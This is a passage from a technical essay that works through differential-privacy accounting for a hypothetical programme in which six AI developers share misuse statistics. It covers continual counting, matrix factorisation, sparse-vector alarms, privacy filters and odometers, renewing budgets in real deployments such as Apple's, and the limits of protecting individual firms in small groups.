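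Gill and colleagues describe α as a per-bit privacy budget and don't state a total for a whole fingerprint, but basic composition gives one. For each bit, the published value is at most e² times as likely under one prompt as under another. The flips are independent, so if two prompts' fingerprints differ in all 768 bits, the ratio can reach (e²)⁷⁶⁸, or e^1,536. The worst-case epsilon for one fingerprint is therefore 1,536, compared with 0.1 for a weekly table. The test with 100,000 entries used a different language model, and its storage figures imply fingerprints of about 3,072 bits, which gives a total of about 6,144.

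Better accounting does not restore the privacy guarantee, because 88% of the noisy bits are correct and few of the losses cancel. For two fingerprints that differ in every bit, the average loss is about 1,170. The fingerprints of two unrelated prompts would typically differ in about half their bits, which still gives a worst-case loss of 768.

Someone who suspects that a person wrote a particular prompt can check by running the prompt through the same steps and comparing the result with the published fingerprint. If the guess is right, the two will differ in about 92 bits, give or take 9. Random fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, give or take 14. The noise therefore does almost nothing to stop someone from confirming a correct guess.

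Users' main protections are the removal of personal details and the difficulty of turning 768 signs back into text. Gill and colleagues didn't test attacks that try to reconstruct the prompt, and they leave the choice of privacy budget to each organisation's privacy team.

A smaller α would not solve the problem. At α = 0.25, the worst-case total is still 192, but the F1 score falls to 0.65, slightly below what BinaryShield would get by calling every pair a match. A fingerprint is useful because it shows whether two prompts are alike, and a strong privacy guarantee for each prompt would have to hide this similarity. Counts avoid this conflict because they can be informative without revealing much about any one contribution.

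At the end of the BinaryShield process, each service reports how many matches it found. In the paper's example, one service finds two and another finds one. The paper mentions no noise on these counts. A service could send out the fingerprint of a prompt it chose and learn from a count of one, rather than zero, that another service's logs contain something very similar. This may be acceptable within one company. Competitors would need to add noise to the replies, but Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1 would make counts of one and two meaningless, and each further reply about the same person would add to the total privacy loss.

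## Publishing running totals with less noise

Some readers will care more about how many malware reports the developers have received since January than about one week's reports. The aggregator could publish that running total every week, and its accuracy depends heavily on where the aggregator adds the noise. Researchers call this problem continual counting. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) describes the standard version, in which each person takes part in at most one event and the publisher releases the count so far at every step.

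In the comparison below, the aggregator publishes 52 weekly totals. The unit of protection is one misuse report, which counts in one category and only in the week it arrives. Each report has a total epsilon of 1 for the year. With an epsilon of 0.1, all the Laplace errors would be ten times as large.

### Fresh noise or summed weeks

Suppose the aggregator adds fresh Laplace noise to every running total. A report from the first week counts toward all 52 totals, so protecting it requires the same noise scale as protecting an account that appears in all 52 weekly tables. Under basic composition that scale is 52, so the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 74.

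It is much better to add noise to each week's count of new reports and then sum the noisy counts. Each report affects only one weekly count, so by parallel composition every count can have an epsilon of 1, which gives its noise a standard deviation of 1.4. Summing the counts afterward causes no further privacy loss. The noise in the running total has a standard deviation of √(2t) after t weeks, which is only 10.2 at week 52.

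### The binary tree

Around 2010, Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum, and independently Chan, Shi and Song, proposed the binary tree mechanism to slow this build-up. The aggregator adds noise to the counts for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks, then adds up as few blocks as possible to get each running total. The total for week 52 uses three blocks, covering weeks 1–32, 33–48 and 49–52. Each total uses at most one block of each length, so the number of noise terms grows with the logarithm of the number of weeks.

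The drawback is that each report belongs to six blocks, one of each length, so the noise scale rises from 1 to 6. *Count on Your Elders* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula by which each block adds a variance of 2 × 6², or 72. The total at week 52 uses three blocks, so its standard deviation is 14.7. It would be about 17 if the aggregator also allowed for a 64-week block, which no total in the year needs. The standard deviation also varies a lot from week to week, falling from 19 in week 31, which needs five blocks, to 8.5 in week 32, which needs one.

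The tree is therefore less accurate at week 52 than summing the weeks, even though its error grows more slowly. Comparing each method's worst week, the tree becomes more accurate only after about 900 releases, which would take 17 years of weekly totals or two and a half years of daily ones.

Andersson and colleagues improve the tree by using longer blocks and allowing subtraction. With single weeks and 11-week blocks, each report belongs to only two blocks, so the noise scale is 2. The total through week 52 is then five 11-week blocks minus three single weeks, and the eight noise terms together have a standard deviation of 8. The noisiest weekly total has a standard deviation of 8.9. The fifth block runs until week 55, but the aggregator can draw its noise early because the counts for weeks 53 to 55 cancel out of the total.

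### Matrix factorisation

All these methods are special cases of matrix factorisation. Let x be the list of 52 weekly counts, and let A be the 52 × 52 matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so that Ax is the list of running totals. The aggregator splits A into two factors, A = LR, and publishes

L(Rx + z) = Ax + Lz

where z is independent noise. R determines which combinations of weeks receive noise, and L determines how the aggregator combines the results. With Laplace noise, the standard deviation at week t is

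(√2 / ε) × (largest column sum of R, ignoring signs) × (length of row t of L)

where the length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Fresh noise on every total corresponds to R = A, with a column sum of 52 and rows of length 1. For summed weeks, L = A instead, so the column sum is 1 and the last row has length √52. In the binary tree, both factors consist of zeros and ones that mark the blocks.

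Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, searched by computer for better factors, allowing entries other than zeros and ones. With their factors for 64 releases, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.7 in the worst week at an epsilon of 1, and a 52-week series can use the first 52 rows. For a rare category with two reports a week, the total would reach 104 by the end of the year, give or take about 11 (two standard deviations). Adding up the noisy weekly counts instead would widen that margin to 20.

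These designs assume the number of releases is known in advance. *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (2025) deals with a series with no planned end, which may be closer to how a sharing programme would run.

### Cancelling Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise scales with the length of R's longest column instead of the largest column sum. A first-week report that appears in 52 totals therefore counts as √52 instead of 52. For an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, a figure that one report can change by 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 4.2. At week 52, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 30.5 whether the developer adds fresh noise to every total or sums the noisy weekly counts.

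Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain how to make running totals less noisy by cancelling old noise. Suppose the aggregator adds a new draw of noise to each week's count and subtracts 86% of the previous week's draw. By week 52, the running total contains the latest draw in full but only 14% of each of the 51 earlier draws. Later figures can be used to learn something about earlier noise, so each draw needs a standard deviation of 8.3, about twice as large as before. Even so, the total at week 52 has a standard deviation of only 11.7.

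The square-root factorisation, in which L and R are the same matrix, spreads the cancellation over more weeks. It subtracts half of last week's draw, an eighth of the one before, a sixteenth of the one before that, and smaller fractions of earlier draws. With the same noise, early reports get less protection than later ones, so the noise must be large enough to protect the early reports. Henzinger, Kalinin and Upadhyay (2025), in *Normalized Square Root*, rescale the columns of R so that reports from every week get the same protection.

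Their formulas give worst-week errors of about 2.3 for the original factorisation and 2.1 for the rescaled one, compared with 7.2 for either plain method. These figures are for a Gaussian privacy parameter μ of 1, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.9 at a delta of one in a million. An epsilon of 1 at the same delta requires a μ of about 0.24, which raises both factorisations' errors, to about 9.8 and 9.

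| Method | Laplace, ε = 1, δ = 0 | Gaussian, ε = 1, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 74 | 30.5 |
| Summed weeks | 10.2 | 30.5 |
| Binary tree | 19 | 23 |
| Best factorisation above | 5.7 | 9 |

The table gives the standard deviation in the worst week. Factorisation is the most accurate method with either kind of noise. For protecting single reports, Laplace noise gives a smaller error and a guarantee without a delta.

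Cancellation makes the counts for individual weeks less accurate. A reader can get a week's count by subtracting the previous running total from that week's total, but in the 86% example the noise in the result has a standard deviation of 10.9 instead of 4.2. In a 40-step example from Pillutla and colleagues, correlated noise reduced the typical error in the totals from 6.0 to 2.3 but raised it for single steps from 1.1 to 1.7. If readers mainly want to spot changes from week to week, the aggregator should add independent noise to the weekly counts.

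Research in 2026 also established how slowly the error can grow. Bairaktari and colleagues proved that, under privacy guarantees without a delta, no method's largest expected error can grow more slowly than the binary tree's, even if the publisher knows the whole series in advance. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Harrison and Leeman (2026) extended this result to average squared error and to guarantees with a delta. If delta is below one divided by the number of releases, as it is here, a tree with Laplace noise already has the best possible growth rate.

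OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found Harrison and Leeman's proof, and *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Upadhyay, 2026) explains it in detail. The proof uses random data with a change hidden at a random point. If the totals were too accurate, an observer could find the change from the step it leaves in them, which would violate the privacy guarantee. Any further improvement must therefore come from constant factors. For long series, Arkhipov and Kalinin's factors already reduce the binary tree's worst squared error about 25-fold, without changing its growth rate.

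### Accounts that are active every week

The guarantees so far protect a single report. An account that generates one report every week for 52 weeks changes the final total by 52. That is nine times the standard deviation of the noise in the best Laplace factorisation, so the noise would hardly hide the account. By basic composition, the account's total epsilon is 52 if the noisy weekly counts are summed and 26.5 if every total gets fresh noise. For the binary tree and other factorisations, the general upper limit on epsilon is also 52.

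To give such an account an epsilon of 1 with Gaussian noise, the aggregator would need a standard deviation of about 220 at week 52. Summing the noisy weekly counts achieves this, and correlating the noise across weeks can't reduce it, because even a single Gaussian figure that one account can change by 52 needs that much noise. The distinction between protecting single events and protecting people goes back to the first papers on continual counting. According to *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023), Dwork and colleagues considered both, while Chan and colleagues protected only single events.

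The developers could avoid the problem by making the running total the number of different accounts caught since January. Each account would then add 1 in the first week that a developer catches it and nothing afterwards, so every error in the table above would apply with a whole account as the unit of protection. Each developer would have to remember which accounts it had already counted, and the total would no longer show whether old accounts were still active. For a count that can also fall, such as the number of accounts currently suspended, *Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully Dynamic Streams* (2026) adapts factorisation to items that leave as well as join.

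### Reusing old noise

Averaging many releases cancels the noise only if the noise is new each time. Memoisation prevents this by storing a noisy answer and reusing it. *RAPPOR* (2014) describes a Google system in which each user's device randomises the answer to a question once and from then on uses the stored result in place of the truth. Suppose the device uses randomised response for a yes-or-no question, and the stored answer has a 75% chance of being correct. The epsilon is then ln(3), or about 1.1, and repeating the stored answer a thousand times reveals nothing more. If the device randomised the answer anew each week, the total epsilon after 52 weeks would be about 57 under basic composition.

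This makes memoisation suitable for an account that is active every week, as long as nothing about it changes. According to the RAPPOR paper, the long-term protection is fully effective only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. Suppose an account moves from "not suspected" to "suspected", and the developer stores a separate random answer for each status. The two stored answers differ 62.5% of the time, and when they do, the published answer changes in the same week as the status. An account with a constant status can't produce such a change, so no finite epsilon bounds the resulting privacy loss.

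RAPPOR adds a second layer of noise, drawn anew for each report, which makes the change harder to detect in any one report. But an observer can average out this layer over many reports and recover the stored answers.

Reusing noise for totals has the same weakness. If the aggregator repeated the previous week's noisy malware count whenever the true count was unchanged, anyone who saw a new figure could infer that the true count had changed. The aggregator could safely draw new figures on fixed dates, whether or not the counts had changed, but this is the same as publishing less often.

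### Alarms instead of figures

Developers may not need a figure every week if they only want to know when a category spikes. The sparse vector technique can detect spikes, and most of its privacy loss comes from the alarms. The aggregator picks a threshold and adds noise to it once. Every week it adds new noise to each count and publishes only whether the result is above or below the noisy threshold. It stops at the first alarm. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) contrasts two analyses of this procedure. Ordinary composition gives a total epsilon that grows with the number of comparisons, while a more careful proof gives one that stays the same.

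In the standard version, the threshold has Laplace noise of scale 2/ε and each count has noise of scale 4/ε. Suppose one account raises the count by 1 every week. Raising the noisy threshold by 1 as well would keep every quiet week quiet, and a shift of that size changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Only the week of the alarm needs a further adjustment, a shift of at most 2 in that count's noise, which changes the probability by at most another factor of e^(ε/2). The two factors multiply to at most e^ε, however many quiet weeks there were.

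The same epsilon therefore covers an account that is active every week. None of the methods for running totals achieved this without much more noise. The same epsilon also covers an account counted in all 20 categories, because the privacy loss depends on how much the account can change any one count, not on how many counts it changes.

Checking 20 categories in the weekly table means 1,040 comparisons a year. With a yearly epsilon of 1 and thresholds set 40 above each category's usual count, the noise would cause a false alarm in at most about 3% of years. If a category usually has 20 accounts and its threshold is 60, a jump to 70 would trigger the alarm about 95% of the time. Readers of the Gaussian weekly tables with a yearly epsilon of 1 per account would need thresholds about 120 above the usual counts to get as few false alarms. Both margins would have to be larger if the true counts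 also vary naturally.

This advantage lasts for only a few alarms, because the aggregator has to restart the procedure and spend epsilon again to continue after each one. If three alarms share a yearly epsilon of 1 equally, the margin rises to about 120, and the developers might as well publish the weekly tables and get the figures too. The technique therefore suits rare emergencies better than categories that spike every month. An alarm also doesn't reveal the size of the spike, but a version in *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025) publishes a private estimate of the value that crossed the threshold.

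Developers should use a well-checked version, because the proofs are easy to get wrong. According to *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017), researchers believed that at least six variants were private, but later found mistakes in four of them. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) showed that the variants it examined, which supposedly allowed any number of alarms with no extra privacy loss, do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite epsilon. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) provides a computer-checked proof for a version in which the publisher fixes all the questions in advance. That proof would cover a list of 20 categories and 52 weeks, but not questions that developers add after seeing an alarm.

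## Setting and enforcing a total privacy budget

A sharing programme would probably have no planned end, and an incident could change what the developers want to know and how accurately they need to know it. During a malware outbreak, for example, they might want daily tables with half the usual noise. The square-root and exact totals calculated so far allow the developers to change their questions, but require them to fix the number of releases and each release's epsilon in advance.

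Those totals rely on positive and negative losses partly cancelling out. They hold at one chosen point, such as week 52, with a small chance of failure. The loss can exceed the limit in an earlier week and then fall below it, and a programme that ends whenever its tables have revealed something interesting might end in such a week. If the developers reduce the noise after some results but not others, the epsilons in the formula also depend on the same noise as the loss that the formula is meant to limit.

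*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers et al., 2016) was the first paper to study this problem. It notes that it isn't clear how to define differential privacy when the epsilons depend on earlier results, and it proposes two tools. A privacy filter uses a total set in advance and stops the series before a release would exceed it. A privacy odometer needs no preset total and gives, at any point, an upper limit on the privacy loss so far.

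Setting and enforcing a total budget is trivial under basic composition. The aggregator adds up the epsilons, and *DDUO* (2021) points out that choosing them along the way adds no extra privacy loss. It is harder to do this while keeping the lower totals that advanced composition gives.

### How a filter works

The 2016 filter matched advanced composition only up to constant factors, which were large enough to make it impractical. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023) removed those factors in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*. Their filter keeps a running sum of rho, which is ε²/2 for a release without a delta. Before each release, the aggregator adds the new rho to the sum and goes ahead only if the result is within the budget. The total epsilon for the series is then at most what the zero-concentrated formula gives for a fixed plan with the same rho budget. Whitehouse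 and colleagues compare that formula with a version of advanced composition whose drift term is about half as large as in the formula given earlier. For 52 weekly tables, the two formulas give totals that differ by only about 0.0002. If releases have deltas of their own, the filter adds those up too and stops when either sum would exceed its limit.

The proof treats the series as a game of chance that never favours the player. Let Z be the privacy loss so far and R the rho spent so far. For any order q above 1, define

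M = e^((q−1)(Z − qR))

M starts at 1. Each release changes Z by a random amount and raises R by that release's rho. The definition of rho ensures that the average of M doesn't rise, whatever epsilon the developers choose for the release. Choosing when to stop can't raise the average either, so it is still at most 1 when the series ends. Because the filter also keeps R within ρ, the average of e^((q−1)Z) is at most e^(q(q−1)ρ), which is the zero-concentrated condition for the whole series.

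Being able to change the epsilons along the way still gives a higher total privacy loss than the exact total for a fixed plan, 4.05 instead of 3.2 for 52 weekly tables. In 2023, Whitehouse and colleagues listed exact composition with changeable epsilons as an open problem. With Gaussian noise, this flexibility doesn't raise the total, because filters published in 2022 add up the squares of the μs just as the exact formula for a fixed plan does.

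### A year with an emergency

Suppose the six developers set a yearly rho budget of 0.3 for each account. With a delta of one in a million, this gives a total epsilon of 4.37. A weekly table uses 0.005 of the budget, so 52 of them would use 0.26 and leave 0.04. After the table for week 20, a security company publicly reports a malware campaign, and the developers order five daily tables with an epsilon of 0.2 each. Each daily table uses 0.2²/2, or 0.02, as much as four weekly tables.

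| Releases | Cost in rho | Spent so far | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weekly tables at ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 daily tables at ε = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 20 weekly tables at ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Table for week 41 | 0.005 | Refused | 0 |

The emergency uses a third of the budget. If the developers then return to their usual noise, the filter stops them after week 40. A filter that added epsilons, with the same total of 4.37, would have stopped them after week 33.

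But they can change their usual noise level. If they spread the remaining 0.1 over the last 32 weeks, each table can have an epsilon of 0.079, and 95% of its errors fall within ±38 instead of ±30. They could also publish every two weeks, with 95% of errors within about ±27. The filter covers a choice made in week 21 based on what the emergency tables revealed, which a theorem for fixed plans wouldn't.

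Reserving a third of the budget from the start would have given all 52 weekly tables the same error range of ±34. With Gaussian noise and the stricter yearly epsilon of 1, the same reserve would widen the weekly error range from ±60 to about ±73 and leave enough budget for five emergency tables with errors of about ±32.

It matters that the emergency in this example began with a public report. Daily tables triggered by a developer's exact counts would leak those counts, like the special malware tables discussed earlier, and the ledger (the record of the programme's privacy loss so far) would not account for the leak. The developers would need a trigger that doesn't depend on the raw data, or a noisy alarm whose own privacy loss is recorded in the ledger.

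### Reading an odometer

An odometer lets a programme report its privacy loss without committing to a limit. The probability that the loss ever exceeds the odometer's reading must be at most δ, and Rogers and colleagues proved that this requirement makes any odometer somewhat looser than a filter. Their own odometer was much looser. By the formula that Whitehouse and colleagues give for it, with 10,000 accounts in the data, it would show about 6.5 after 52 weekly tables, while simply adding the epsilons gives 5.2.

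Whitehouse and colleagues offer three tighter versions. One of them, the mixture odometer, depends on V, the sum of the squared epsilons so far, and on a positive number γ chosen in advance:

reading = √(2(V + γ) × ln((1/δ) × √((V + γ)/γ))) + V/2

The value of γ determines where the reading is tightest. The filter odometer is even tighter near one chosen point but looser far from it. Below, both odometers are tuned for 52 weekly tables, with delta set to one in a million.

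| Tables so far | Sum of epsilons | Fixed plan | Mixture odometer | Filter odometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 520 | 52 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 23.4 |

After ten years of weekly tables, the mixture odometer's bound on privacy loss is only about 8% higher than the bound the developers could have claimed if they had planned all 520 tables from the start. For the first 35 weeks, the sum of the epsilons is lower, and the developers can report it instead because the total privacy loss never exceeds it.

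These readings are for Laplace noise. For releases with a delta, Whitehouse and colleagues require the stricter condition that the privacy loss itself stays below epsilon except with probability delta. They suspect their odometers would fail without it. An odometer tracks privacy loss but doesn't stop releases, so a programme needs a filter to enforce a promised limit. It can use the odometer for its public reports.

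### Budgets that renew

A permanent privacy budget would eventually run out and end the programme, so organisations often reset it every day, month or year. The privacy guarantee then covers what someone does within one period. The table below assumes that each period has an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, and that an account uses its full allowance every period. Each cell shows the lower of the totals given by basic composition and zero-concentrated differential privacy. The zero-concentrated totals use a delta of one in a million.

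| Budget renews | After a month | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 30 | 283 | 1,137 |
| Every month | 1 | 12 | 60 |
| Every year | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In every row, the total grows without limit as long as the account remains in the data, and the accounts that remain longest may be the ones developers have warned repeatedly or are still watching. Renewing the budget on fixed dates also allows releases to use up one yearly budget in late December and the next in early January, which gives an account a total epsilon of 2 within a few weeks. A rolling limit, which counts the privacy loss from the past 52 weeks at every release, would prevent this, but the total would still grow over the long term.

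Desfontaines, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, explains why budgets for different periods are hard to compare. A system with an epsilon of 0.2 per user per day protects a single day better than one with an epsilon of 3 per user per month. Over a whole month, though, the daily epsilons add up to 6, so the monthly system gives better protection.

NIST's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), which was replaced by a final version in March 2025, warns that limits that reset periodically "can be much weaker". A monthly limit protects what someone does in one month but not what they do every month. Near and Darais's safest default is to protect everything a user contributes over the whole life of the data. They describe an epsilon of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases, and add that many deployments have used values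 of up to 20, whose effect depends heavily on the situation. They also advise publishing the original parameters, such as rho, next to any converted epsilon, because a large delta can make the epsilon look small. In their example, a rho of 0.1 corresponds to an epsilon of 1.45 at a delta of 10⁻² and 4.39 at a delta of 10⁻²⁰.

### Apple's daily allowance

The best-known dispute over renewal concerned Apple, which began collecting differentially private data from users' devices in 2016 without publishing its parameters. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the parameters by taking apart the software and watching it run. Each item sent to Apple, such as an emoji or a new word, had an epsilon of 1 or 2, within the usual range. But the daily allowances for the four features Apple had announced added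 up to 16: ten for links into apps, four for new words, and one each for emoji and search. The actual daily maximum was 6 on the Mac, where one of the features didn't yet work, and 14 on iPhones.

The allowance renewed every day, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days and then used many in several languages could send ten a day for the next two days. Tang and colleagues found no lifetime limit. They also found that Apple had doubled the allowance for new words between two minor versions of the operating system, and that a test version of the next iPhone software raised the daily total by at least 29. Users had no way to know about either change.

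In 2017, 9to5Mac reported that Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, had called an epsilon of 14 a day "relatively pointless" as a safeguard. An epsilon of 14 lets an observer's odds of being right about a person's data grow by a factor of up to 1.2 million. Access Now, a digital-rights group, objected to Apple's daily renewal of the budget, arguing that it defeated much of the purpose of having one. According to *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (2018), the large deployments of the time, not only Apple's, kept recollecting data with methods designed for a single use, and so gave no meaningful guarantee over long periods.

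Apple has since published its parameters. Desfontaines lists epsilon values of 2 to 16 per user per day, depending on the feature, which add up to 54 per day for someone who triggers every feature. Apple adds the noise on each device, which requires a larger epsilon than adding it at an aggregator to get the same accuracy. Apple also removes identifiers, so users probably have more protection than these figures reflect.

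### What other deployments spend

Most of the regular deployments in Desfontaines's list also renew their budgets. The last column below is the stated epsilon multiplied by the number of periods in a year, for someone whose data is included in every period.

| System | Stated epsilon | Period | Sum over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows app-use statistics | 1.67 | Six hours | 2,441 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.72 | One day | 263 |
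| LinkedIn audience queries | 34.9 | One month, per analyst | 419 |
| Microsoft's apparent standard for machine learning | 4 | Six months | 8 |

These sums are crude. Wikipedia's operator also reports a rho of 0.015 per day, and adding up the rhos gives a yearly epsilon of about 21, at a delta of one in 100,000, instead of 263. For the other systems the list gives only epsilons, so an outsider can't calculate a much tighter bound than the plain sum. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found a median epsilon of 2.7 for commercial systems, 5.8 for government and non-profit ones, and 0.1 for academic research. Many of the epsilons behind these medians were converted to daily values, so the medians are a poor guide to the privacy loss of someone whose data is included for a year.

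Another LinkedIn product, a monthly report on hiring, covers three months of data in each issue. One job change therefore appears in three reports, so Desfontaines triples the published epsilon to 14.4. Misuse tables could easily have the same problem. If a monthly table covered the past quarter, each suspension would count against the privacy budget three times.

The 2020 US census instead gave each product a fixed budget with no renewal, because the Census Bureau collected the data only once. These budgets ranged from a rho of about 2.5 for a supplementary file to 19.8 for one of the detailed files. Across the six products in Desfontaines's list, they add up to about 55, or an epsilon of about 106 at a delta of one in 100,000, for a person whose record counts fully in all of them. The census definition replaces one record with another, which makes these numbers larger than they would be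 if it added or removed one. Even so, the file for drawing electoral districts, at a rho of 2.63, used as much privacy budget as ten years of weekly misuse tables, so a budget with no renewal is not necessarily strict.

The Differential Privacy Deployments Registry, introduced in OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), should make such comparisons easier. But entries are voluntary, and the lowest of the registry's three levels requires only basic facts, such as who publishes the data and why. The unit of protection and the privacy-loss parameters become compulsory at the second level (OpenDP, *Transparency Tiers*). In the NIST draft *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), Altman, Ayalde and colleagues hope that regulators will use the registry as a benchmark. They also note that engineers already treat the few published figures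 as standards, which could spread a large epsilon as easily as a small one.

### Choices for the six developers

The aggregator is best placed to keep the ledger, because it sees every combined release before publication. The ledger would also have to include any noisy tables that the developers publish separately, since the same account may appear in both. It can't account for exact figures, such as the precise number of accounts banned for malware in a developer's own transparency report, because they have no finite epsilon. Near and Darais warn that adding noise to one release doesn't reduce the risks of another release without noise. The six developers would need to agree on what each may publish alone.

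A developer can publish a single privacy-loss ledger covering all accounts, as long as the epsilons in it depend only on published results. Keeping a separate ledger for each account would waste less budget, because a table would count only against the accounts that appear in it. But those ledgers would amount to a list of suspects and their histories, and even announcing that an account's budget had run out would reveal something about that account.

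The developers also need to decide together who can use the budget. LinkedIn gives each analyst a separate monthly budget, which protects users only as long as the analysts don't pool their answers. If each of the six developers had its own yearly rho of 0.3 for questions about the combined data, the total could reach 1.8, and the yearly epsilon would be 11.8 instead of 4.37. It would be safer to share one budget, with a fixed part for weekly tables and a reserve that the developers can use only if, say, four of them agree. Without that rule, one developer could use up the shared budget early in the year and leave the others with nothing for an emergency in November.

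When the budget runs out, the guarantee holds only if the aggregator stops releasing tables. The developers would be under most pressure to make an exception during an attack, when another table seems most valuable. An attacker might exploit the limit by staging a conspicuous campaign early in the year, waiting for the emergency tables to use up the budget, and then starting the real campaign. Reserving part of the budget for each quarter would limit the damage. The developers could also raise the total, but then they should announce the new, weaker guarantee before the next release. Apple's users never received such an announcement.

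Their one other way to continue would be to have the aggregator open a new ledger for accounts that a developer first catches after the budget has run out, and publish tables that count only those accounts. These accounts have not yet lost any privacy, although the single ledger counts them as if they had been in every table since January. The new tables would reveal new campaigns but would miss renewed activity by older accounts.

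Deleting old data does not restore any of the budget. The published tables remain public, and an observer can still combine them with later ones after the developers erase the underlying records. If the same account appears again next year, its new losses add to the old ones. Deletion does prevent further losses from the erased records, and it protects them from theft or a court order. But a developer that deletes its account identifiers can no longer tell whether an account is new, so it would have to keep adding that account's losses to the old total.

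## Few firms and rare events

The budgets described so far limit what readers can learn about an account. Developers also have their own records to hide, such as how many accounts they banned and how often their safeguards failed. A developer that bans far more fraudsters than its competitors may have better detection or weaker safeguards, and outsiders could easily assume its safeguards are weaker.

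### Why protecting accounts does not protect developers

Suppose one of the six developers caught 900 of this week's 4,000 phishing accounts. The noise in the weekly table hides whether it caught 900 or 901. But if the developer fixes a weakness and its count drops to 300, the published total falls by about 600, far more than errors of ±30 can hide. Someone who knows the other five counts can work out this developer's count to within about 30. Removing the developer from the data removes 900 phishing accounts, so its epsilon is 90 for that category alone. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it hides the separate counts from the aggregator but leaves the total unchanged.

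To hide a developer, the aggregator would have to treat all of that developer's accounts as one unit. If each developer could contribute at most 2,000 accounts to a table, the sensitivity would be 2,000. Even with an epsilon of 1 instead of 0.1, 95% of errors would fall within ±6,000, a margin larger than the phishing count.

Repeated publication also reduces privacy more for developers than for most accounts, because a suspended account usually appears in one table while a developer appears in all of them. With Gaussian noise and a yearly epsilon of 1, errors of ±60 were enough to protect an account in all 52 weekly tables, but protecting a developer would take errors of ±120,000.

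According to *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025), such methods can work only when the patterns of interest are much larger than the unit of protection. If six developers share data and the unit is one developer's data, that unit is on average a sixth of the total.

### A survey of 100 firms, or ten

Clark and colleagues use a hypothetical survey of security patches to show how the number of firms affects accuracy. With 100 firms and an epsilon of 1, the noise in the average has a scale of 0.01. If the true average is 0.5, the published figure will fall between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough to tell whether the industry keeps its systems up to date.

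The average also reveals little about any one firm. Suppose an observer knows the figures for 99 firms, which average 0.5. The true average for all 100 is about 0.495 if the last firm has patched nothing and 0.505 if it has patched everything. A published figure of 0.5 is equally likely in both cases. A figure of 0.48 is 2.7 times as likely if the firm has patched nothing as if it has patched everything, so the observer can guess that the firm's share is low but can't be sure.

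With only ten firms, each firm can move the average by 0.1. At the same epsilon, a true average of 0.5 could be published as anything from 0.2 to 0.8. *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* (Clark, 2023), the first version of the study, called such a result "essentially useless". Bringing the error back to ±0.03 requires an epsilon of 10, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of up to 22,026.

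The noise in an average of n firms has scale 1/(nε). An observer who knows every other firm's figure can multiply the published average by n and subtract those figures, which leaves the last firm's figure plus noise of scale 1/ε. For a given ε, adding firms therefore makes the average more accurate without changing the protection of any single firm, which depends only on ε.

| Firms | Epsilon | 95% error in the average | 95% error in the last firm's figure |
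|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | ±0.03 | ±3 |
| 10 | 1 | ±0.3 | ±3 |
| 10 | 10 | ±0.03 | ±0.3 |
| 6 | 1 | ±0.5 | ±3 |
| 6 | 16.7 | ±0.03 | ±0.18 |

Suppose the six developers want to publish the average share of red-team attacks that got past their safeguards, a number between 0 and 1. A single release at an epsilon of 1 would have an error of about ±0.5. That makes it nearly useless, because always guessing 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. If the developers published the average every month with a yearly epsilon of 1, Gaussian noise would produce errors of about ±4.8.

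A contribution cap would reduce the error, but not enough. If the developers agreed to count any failure rate above 10% as 10%, the error in a single release would fall to ±0.05 (5 percentage points), which is still larger than a typical failure rate of 4%. The cap would also hide how far the highest rates exceeded 10%.

### When an average exposes every member

Averages can also harm firms in a way that differential privacy is not meant to prevent, which Clark and colleagues call the binomial pathology. Many combinations of patching records give an average of 0.5, but an average of 0 means that every firm has patched nothing, just as there are many ways to draw 50 balls from an urn of 100 but only one way to draw none. The same is true of drawing all 100. With noise of ±0.03, readers would still conclude that the industry had patched almost nothing, and no firm could plausibly claim to be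 the exception.

The problem starts sooner in a small group. If the exact average across 100 firms is 5%, five of them could have patched all their systems. With six firms, the same average means the shares add up to only 30%, so no firm can have patched more than 30% of its systems.

As with the study linking red wine to cancer, readers would draw much the same conclusion if any one firm had stayed out of the survey, and that conclusion would also harm firms that did stay out. Clark and colleagues point out that the prospect of this harm may still deter firms from volunteering. Firms may also worry that the statistics will strengthen the case for regulating their industry. With six developers, enough noise to protect each one would hide every average, including an extreme one.

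### Changing the questions

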